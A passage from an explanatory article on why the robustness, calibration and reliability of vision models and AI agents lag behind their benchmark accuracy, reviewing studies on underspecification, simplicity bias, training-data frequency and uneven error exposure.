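For vision models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. They counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks for chat models correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

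| Vision test | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 97.9% |
| Robust accuracy under projected gradient descent, 8/255 | −41.8% |
| Brier score (confidence and accuracy combined) | 98.5% |
| Calibration error | 15.2% |

The first two rows use 63 adversarially trained networks, and the last two use 44 ordinary ones. Ren and colleagues found the same division in language models. Scores on older adversarial text tests mostly rose with capability, but more capable models were less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

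The figure for gradient attacks is negative because, among networks available at one time, those trained for more robustness tend to lose clean accuracy. It doesn't mean that robustness declines over time, since the leading networks have improved on both measures.

A correlation also can't show how fast a score rises. Suppose each new model gains 5 points on ImageNet and a tenth of a point on some robustness test. The correlation would be 100%, even though robustness had barely changed. The ImageNet-A finding rules out a separate ranking of models by robustness, but ruling out a lag requires rates of improvement like those of Richards and colleagues.

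Robustness to corruptions, which Ren and colleagues did not include, seems to follow standard accuracy less closely. In tests reported in *DINOv3*, the SigLIP 2 encoder was 1.8 points more accurate than DINOv2 on ImageNet but had a worse ImageNet-C error score, 30.0 against 24.1.

### When confidence doesn't match accuracy

A loss of accuracy does less damage if the model's confidence falls with it, because a person can then check the doubtful answers. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. To measure this, testers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

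calibration error = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The first bin is off by 10 points and the second by none, so the weighted average error is 5 points. The version in Ren and colleagues' table squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root.

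A distribution shift raises the calibration error of a well-calibrated model unless confidence falls as much as accuracy. For example, a model might have 90% accuracy and 90% average confidence at the hospitals that supplied its training scans, but 75% accuracy and 87% average confidence at a new hospital. Its calibration error at the new hospital would be at least 12 points however the answers are binned, because calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

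Deliberate attacks can make calibration error far larger. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit classifier in 2014, its confident mistakes implied a calibration error of more than 75 percentage points.

The other measure in the table, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. For the confidence given to the chosen answer, it splits into two parts:

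Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

where *c* is the stated confidence and *p* is how often answers with that confidence are right. Only the first part measures calibration. The second is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.01 when *p* is 99%, so an accurate model gets a good Brier score almost automatically. That explains the correlation of 98.5%. A developer who reports a better Brier score for a new model may only be reporting that it is more accurate.

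More accurate networks were not reliably better calibrated; Ren and colleagues found only a low correlation between accuracy and calibration. They measured this on ordinary ImageNet images, so the result doesn't show how well confidence adjusts to damaged images or images from a new source.

### Agents over two years

The most direct comparison of reliability and capability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues, though it studies agents, not vision models. The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models over 18 months. The final version covers 15 models over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

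The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made a fifth of tool calls fail and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

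The overall reliability score averages three scores between 0 and 1, for consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Here too, the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent has 12.9% accuracy and a reliability of 0.69, and the most accurate has 79.2% and 0.84. The most accurate agent's accuracy is six times as high, but its reliability is only about a fifth higher. The gap between the two gains is much smaller when they are measured as reductions in the distance from a perfect score, which are 76% for accuracy and 48% for reliability.

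The score was also unlikely to rise as steeply as accuracy. An agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent on it. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. On GAIA, the least and most accurate agents both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, while an agent with 34.4% accuracy has 0.58. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because they want to measure what failures are like separately from how many there are. Their result therefore means that the remaining failures are about as unpredictable as before, but users of the newer agents meet fewer of them.

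Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability as one minus the Brier score, so an agent that is already right more than half the time can raise its score simply by failing less often.

The main finding held after the researchers corrected two problems in the preprint. The formula for consistency had given a zero to every task on which the five attempts did not all agree, and an audit found that agents could access GAIA's answers, for example through copies on the web.

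Robustness was high for most models when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions did more harm, especially on GAIA.

### Can models flag their own likely failures?

A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure *discrimination*, the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A model that assigned confidence at random would score about 0.5.

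Newer agents are better calibrated, but on GAIA discrimination has not clearly improved and is worse in some of the most recent models. It ranges from 0.57 to 0.80, and the most accurate agent has the lowest value.

On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, but it started out poor. For most models, leaving out the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than leaving out answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. These results concern the confidence that agents state when asked. Methods that use a model's internal probabilities might work better, but companies often don't give customers access to those probabilities.

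Asadi and colleagues provide some evidence about multimodal models in particular. In their tests, frontier models often described images that were missing. A model that doesn't report a missing image can hardly be relied on to report a blurred one, though we can't infer how often models fail to report blurred images from how often they fail to report missing ones.

### The case that there is no general lag

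Accuracy has improved more on several robustness tests than on the standard test, so the scores don't support the claim that reliability has lagged on every test. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on ImageNet, 1.9 on ImageNet-V2, 5.2 on ImageNet-A, 5.9 on sketches, 10.0 on renditions and 12.6 on ObjectNet. The gain on each of the five shifted tests was larger than on ImageNet, both in points and as a share of DINOv2's errors.

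Object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object, gives a similar result. *DINOv3* compares detectors on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of shift. The detector built on DINOv3 beat an earlier one by only 0.3 points on COCO (65.6 against 65.3) but by 2.4 on COCO-O (66.4 against 64.0). The DINOv3 detector's effective robustness was 36.8 points, meaning that it scored that far above the baseline's prediction of about 30. The best models had also overtaken people on LAION-C's artificial distortions by 2025.

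One objection is that ImageNet can barely measure further gains in capability, because some of its labels are wrong or debatable. Harder tests show that DINOv3 gained more capability than its 1.1-point rise on ImageNet suggests. On iNaturalist 2021, where models must identify the exact species of a plant or animal, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 89.8%, a 27% reduction in errors. That is more than the reduction on ImageNet-V2 or sketches, about the same as on ImageNet-A, and less than on ObjectNet or renditions. If iNaturalist is the measure of capability, robustness didn't improve faster than capability overall, but it didn't clearly lag either.

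Robustness benchmarks also tend to make reliability appear to lag behind capability, because researchers build them from whatever models currently get wrong. ImageNet-A and WILDS, for example, exclude data that gave existing models no trouble. Once models do well on such a test, researchers move on to a harder one, so the newest tests show large failures even as models improve.

The same argument can't explain away the lag in agents, because Rabanser and colleagues ran old and new models on the same tasks and chose their measures before seeing any results. In their essay *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that progress in reliability can be slower than progress in accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years.

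They don't expect that, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. If the step from 90% to 99% took three years, the step from 99% to 99.9% would take another three. On a chart of accuracy in percentage points, the second step would rise only 0.9 points and look like stagnation. For agents acting alone where mistakes are costly, they think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before the predictability of failures stopped mattering.

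## What could make reliability lag behind capability?

Compared with their progress on ImageNet, models improved more slowly on household objects from around the world but faster on ObjectNet, so an explanation for the lag should not predict one everywhere. The main candidates concern the loss that training minimises, the choice between equally accurate models, the features that networks learn most easily, the pictures that are scarce on the web, and the way people measure success.

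### Rare cases and the average loss

Standard training minimises the average loss over all training pictures, so a group's influence is proportional to its size. Suppose that 1% of the pictures show cows on sand, and that the model's loss is 2.00 on these and 0.20 on the rest. The average is

0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 2.00 = 0.218

Suppose a change to the weights cuts the loss on cows on sand to 0.50 but raises it on all other pictures to 0.22. The first effect lowers the average loss by 0.015 and the second raises it by almost 0.020, so training does not favor the change. Because cows on sand are only 1% of the pictures, the loss on them has to fall by more than 99 times as much as the loss on the other pictures rises for the average to improve.

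Average test accuracy changes little when a model improves on rare cases. If pictures of cows on sand make up 1% of a 10,000-picture test, raising accuracy on them from 50% to 90% adds only 0.4 points to the average, which is hard to tell from random variation.

However, rare cases make up a larger share of the average loss as the model improves on common ones. In this example, cows on sand account for 9% of the average loss at the start, and half of it once the loss on other pictures has fallen to 0.02. Under the average-loss argument, rare cases should therefore improve late, and should remain neglected only if the model lacks the capacity to fit them or training stops too soon.

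Stopping training early can leave a model with high average accuracy but low accuracy on its worst group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, a network given standard training with early stopping averaged 93.8% on the Waterbirds test set. In its worst group, it classified 7.1% of the training images and 6.7% of the test images correctly. Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, reached 86.0% in the worst group with early stopping and averaged 93.2%.

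The argument is weaker for networks that train until they fit all their training data, because their training loss is then close to zero in every group. This is why group DRO without extra regularisation did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. On Waterbirds, it raised that accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

A small group also gives a network few examples to generalise from. Even with group DRO and a strong penalty on large network weights, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. A small group usually has little weight in the training loss too, but that is a separate problem with a different remedy. Neither remedy helps with a hospital or camera that is missing from the training data, because it has no examples to reweight.

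### Fifty networks that differ only in the random seed

The training data may also fail to determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave differently on other data if they use different rules, and testing them on the held-out data can't show which of them is sound.

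D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a model must use a misleading cue to get the best score on the standard test. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink could reflect information missing from the photograph, in which case every model with the best possible score would share this fault. In an underspecified problem, a sound rule would score just as well as one that uses the misleading cue, but training does not favour it.

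To measure the effect, they trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network pre-trained on Google's collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times from the same starting point, varying only the seed and how they initialised the new weights. The table shows average accuracy and the spread, which is the standard deviation between networks in percentage points. The four kinds of damage come from ImageNet-C at full strength.

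| Test | ResNet-50 | Spread | BiT | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

If accuracy was roughly normally distributed, networks with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy scored anywhere from about 15% to 25% on pixelated pictures. Such variation persisted in BiT, a larger model trained on more data. BiT's results varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures but more on pictures with altered contrast. Its 30 versions share their pre-training, so fully separate training runs might differ more.

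Models with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. The ResNet-50s had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but pairs of them gave different answers to 51% of its pictures on average, compared with 25% of the ImageNet pictures from the same classes. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%.

The same team found this in medical models. They fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random initialisation. The ten versions varied more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. For a skin-condition model, accuracy varied more than sampling noise would explain in only one of the four skin types tested, and that result (p = 0.03) could still be due to chance.

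Underspecification explains why a buyer can't tell from a standard score which model will be robust, but it explains much less of the loss of accuracy itself. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50s' accuracy by 56 points on average, and changing the random seed changed that drop by only a few points either way. Even the best of the 50 networks on pixelated pictures was therefore very fragile. On ObjectNet, the networks scored 50 points lower than on ImageNet, with a spread of 0.2.

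Retraining with a new seed samples only the models that this pipeline tends to produce, so a much more robust network with the same ImageNet accuracy might exist outside that set. If so, something must steer training towards fragile networks every time.

### Networks that use only the easiest feature

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. It is often useful, since simple rules tend to work on new examples. But Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the bias can be so strong that a network uses only the easiest predictive feature.

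In their main synthetic dataset, each example consists of 50 numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The first number is between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 numbers falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes with one of these numbers takes four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to predict the class perfectly. Before training, the researchers rotated the data at random so that no single number contained the easy feature by itself.

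They then tested which numbers a trained network used by shuffling a number's values between examples, which preserves the range of values but breaks the link with the class. Shuffling the easy number reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 harder numbers changed neither the network's answers nor the scores behind them, and the result was the same with 249 harder numbers. When the researchers removed the easy number, networks trained on the same amount of data learned the bands in the harder numbers and reached 100% accuracy.

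An image version joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone.

In another test, the easy number predicted the right answer only 95% of the time, while the harder ones still predicted it every time. The networks still relied on the easy number and scored 94% to 95% on new examples, though they could have scored 100% by using the harder ones. Simplicity bias can therefore lower ordinary accuracy as well as robustness.

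Relying on the easy number might also explain some adversarial examples. An attacker would have to alter many of the 50 numbers to fool a classifier that combined them all, but only one to fool a network that relies on the easy number. When Shah and colleagues looked for a single change that would fool a network on most inputs, 99.6% of the change fell on the easy number. The same feature is easiest for different networks, so the same change fools them too. This is an alternative to the view that attacks transfer because networks share useful but non-robust features.

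Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) write in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than any modern vision model.

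The last-layer experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues are a more serious challenge, because they show that a network can learn a harder feature and still not use it in its predictions. When the harder feature was the difference between cars and trucks, a setup close to Shah and colleagues' own image test, the network learned it well enough only if some training images broke the match between the simple and harder features. Extreme simplicity bias may therefore occur only in data without such exceptions, and real datasets nearly always contain some.

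*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) extends the idea to cases without a shortcut. It argues that a model's preference for simple patterns can widen performance gaps between groups even when the groups are the same size, because one is harder to learn. If so, collecting as many pictures from African households as from European ones might not equalise accuracy.

Underspecification and simplicity bias make opposite predictions about retraining. Under underspecification, the seed decides which rule a network learns, so separately trained networks should have different weaknesses and combining them should help, whereas under simplicity bias every network learns the easiest rule and should share the same weakness. On Shah and colleagues' data, combined networks still used only the easiest feature. On ImageNet, all 50 networks shared a large loss, with smaller variation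 between them, which fits a mixture of the two explanations.

### Ten times the data for a few more points

A model can also fail because it has seen too few examples of a concept. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compared how often 4,029 concepts (such as objects, scenes and activities) appear in training data with how well models handle them. They studied ten CLIP models and 24 image generators, with training sets of 3 million to 400 million images. They counted a training example only if its caption named the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the image.

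For CLIP, average accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of examples)

In a hypothetical case, *b* is 10 points and a model trained on 400 examples of a rare snake identifies it with 40% accuracy. The model would need 4,000 examples to reach 50%, 40,000 to reach 60% and 400,000 to reach 70%. If the snake appears in one web picture per million, the 400 examples came from a collection of 400 million pictures, and reaching 60% by collecting more of the web would require a collection of 40 billion. A developer who searched only for pictures of the snake would need about 39,600 more to reach 60%.

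More than two thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the web collections. Concept frequencies were strongly correlated across collections, so switching to another web collection would not fill the gaps. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and its caption also had no concept in common.

Udandarao and colleagues also tested whether models do well on frequent concepts only because the training data contains near copies of the test pictures. From a collection of 200 million training pictures, they removed the 50 million most similar to the tests. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the straight line remained. They also tested models trained on 30 million generated pictures with a different mix of concepts, and the line appeared there too.

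The *Let It Wag!* test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the higher-capacity models, however, each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.58 more points on the rare concepts.

That catching-up fits the formula. If *b* is the same for every concept, making the collection ten times larger raises accuracy by the same number of points on common and rare concepts. In the invented example, accuracy on a concept 1,000 times rarer stays 30 points behind until accuracy on the common one approaches 100%, and then the gap closes. Thin coverage therefore implies that models master rare things late, but not that accuracy on them rises more slowly.

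### Is frequency the cause?

Rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. For example, a wormsnake is difficult to tell from other small snakes however many pictures a model trains on. Later studies tested the link between frequency and accuracy in several ways.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that how often an ImageNet class appears in the training data predicts accuracy on that class less well for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers, and that the relationship weakens further as the training set grows. This is compatible with the straight line Udandarao and colleagues found, because they averaged over many concepts of similar frequency, which hides the variation between them.

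CLIP's training task partly explains why it is less biased towards common classes than an ordinary classifier. An ordinary ImageNet classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 classes at each step, while CLIP compares it only with the captions in the current batch. A batch of 1,024 pictures from Wen and colleagues' captioned version of ImageNet covers only about 600 classes, and a batch of web pictures covers a far smaller share of the concepts on the web. A rare class therefore competes with fewer common ones. When Wen and colleagues gave an ordinary classifier a random subset of the classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions. The pictures were the same, so the effect of rarity depends partly on the training objective.

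*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) changed how often training used each concept. Training CLIP on rare concepts more often made it more accurate on them than a comparison model trained on twice as many samples in total, with negligible loss on common concepts. Some frequent ImageNet classes still did worse than the straight line predicts. Frequency evidently has a causal effect, but this experiment can't distinguish between two explanations. Sampling the same rare image more often has nearly the same effect as giving it more weight in the average loss, and it adds no new examples.

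A combination can be rare even when its parts are common, like a cow on a beach. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma et al., 2025) tested CLIP on pictures whose objects had never occurred together in its training data. Given a description, CLIP ranked the right picture in its top ten results about as often for new combinations as for familiar ones. Success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. If one object has a million examples and another has 100, that mean is 10,000, so one rare object makes CLIP less likely to succeed on the whole combination.

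On this evidence, rare objects are a bigger obstacle than rare combinations. But Wiedemer and colleagues counted a combination as new if no single training caption named all its objects, so CLIP had probably seen some of the "new" combinations in pictures whose captions left objects out. They also tested only combinations of objects. They expect similar results for objects on unusual backgrounds but did not test this.

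### Why users may meet more errors than testers

The average score may be misleading. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes an economic model of AI tools that are excellent at one task and wrong on a similar one. The tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answer at scattered points. It interpolates between these points, and its expected squared error is largest in the middle of each gap. The average expected squared error over a gap of length *X* is *X*/6.

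Gans compares the line to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. Weighted by distance, the average span is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Users whose tasks are spread evenly along the line likewise encounter long gaps more often than they would if every gap were equally likely.

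Let *λ* be the number of known points per unit of length and *CV* the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. The two average errors are

error on a benchmark that counts every gap equally = 1/(6*λ*)

error for users = (1 + *CV*²)/(6*λ*)

For the bridge, *CV* is 0.6, so users experience 36% more error than the benchmark shows. If the points are scattered at random, *CV* is 1 and users experience twice the benchmark error.

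Making the network larger or adding data increases *λ*. With twice as many supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the error halves for both testers and users, but users still experience 36% more error than the benchmark shows. The model explains why good scores and surprising failures can persist together, but it doesn't produce a growing lag. Results on ImageNet-V2 are similar, since the error rate on new pictures stayed at about 1.6 times the rate on the original pictures as both fell.

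The factor of two depends on users' tasks being spread evenly while the benchmark counts every gap once. Many users ask common questions, for which training data is plentiful, so a benchmark of hard problems could underestimate reliability for them.

In these formulas, the benchmark error does not depend on *CV*, so incentives could also favour capability over reliability. A developer whose customers and investors look only at the benchmark score gains nothing by filling the longest gaps first, although users would benefit. Gans calculates that evenness becomes more valuable to users, relative to further scaling, as coverage gets denser.

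This part of the argument is the least tested, because Gans's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how developers choose their priorities. The indirect evidence is mixed. Some recent models do almost perfectly on the well-known test with overlapping circles and crossing lines but poorly on BabyVision, a less established test. This is consistent with developers working on popular tests, though the shapes may just be easier. But the ImageNet-V2 results gave little sign that developers had tuned their models to the original pictures. A better test would compare scores on a robustness benchmark, before and after its publication, with scores on a similar private benchmark over the same period.

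### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about remedies. The last row covers theories in which robustness to attack simply requires more data, parameters or computation.

| Explanation | Failures it fits best | More data of the same kind | More varied data | A changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Rare groups within the training data | Slow gains, since the group's share stays the same | Helps if the group's share grows | Helps directly |
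| Underspecification | Unequal results from equally accurate models | Little effect on the differences | Helps if it shows which rule is wrong | Can help without lowering standard accuracy |
| Simplicity bias | Shortcuts that nearly all models share | No help while the easy cue still works | Helps if it breaks the link between cue and label | Helps if it makes the network use harder features |
| Thin coverage | Rare objects and unfamiliar kinds of image | A few points for each tenfold increase | Large gains on what is added | Smaller gains |
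| Uneven exposure and incentives | Surprising errors from models with good scores | Fewer errors, but the same ratio between users and testers | Helps if it fills the largest gaps | Helps if developers also optimise for users' tasks |
| Costs of robustness | Adversarial examples | Slow gains | Slow gains | Necessary but expensive |

The thin-coverage explanation is best supported for failures on drawings and paintings, because of the experiment that removed such pictures from CLIP's training data. The average-loss argument better explains failures on misleading backgrounds, where sampling the groups equally provides most of the benefit.

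Retraining only the last layer closed most of the regional performance gap on household objects. The mix of images used to fit that layer therefore probably matters more than poor coverage in the original training data.

Thin coverage of concepts can't explain adversarial examples, because attacks succeed even on classes with thousands of training pictures. The training objective is part of the cause, since ordinary training gives attacked images no weight and adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to 74%. For the rest of the gap, theories that robustness requires more resources predict slow progress as resources grow, which is what happened on CIFAR-10. An extreme bias toward simple features would predict no progress until training makes networks use harder ones. In Shah and colleagues' synthetic tests, adversarial training only combined several easy features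 and never used the hard ones, so resource limits and simplicity bias could both be at work.

No experiment has yet compared all these explanations on one dataset, but a fairly simple one could use a group that makes up 1% of the training pictures. One set of models would train on the original pictures, with that group weighted ten times as heavily. Another set would train with ten times as many different pictures of the group, each at a tenth of the usual weight to keep the group's total influence the same. If only the heavier weighting helped, the main cause would be training on average loss, and if only the extra pictures helped, the main cause would be thin coverage. Training each version with many random seeds would show how much underspecification adds.

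Researchers need a separate test for simplicity bias, one that makes the misleading cue harder to learn without changing how well it predicts the label. For example, they could scramble the grass and sand into intricate patterns that still match the animals 99% of the time. The average-loss argument gives no reason for the network to change its rule, because the group sizes stay the same. If the network switched to the animal's shape, it would have relied on the ground because the ground was easier to learn.
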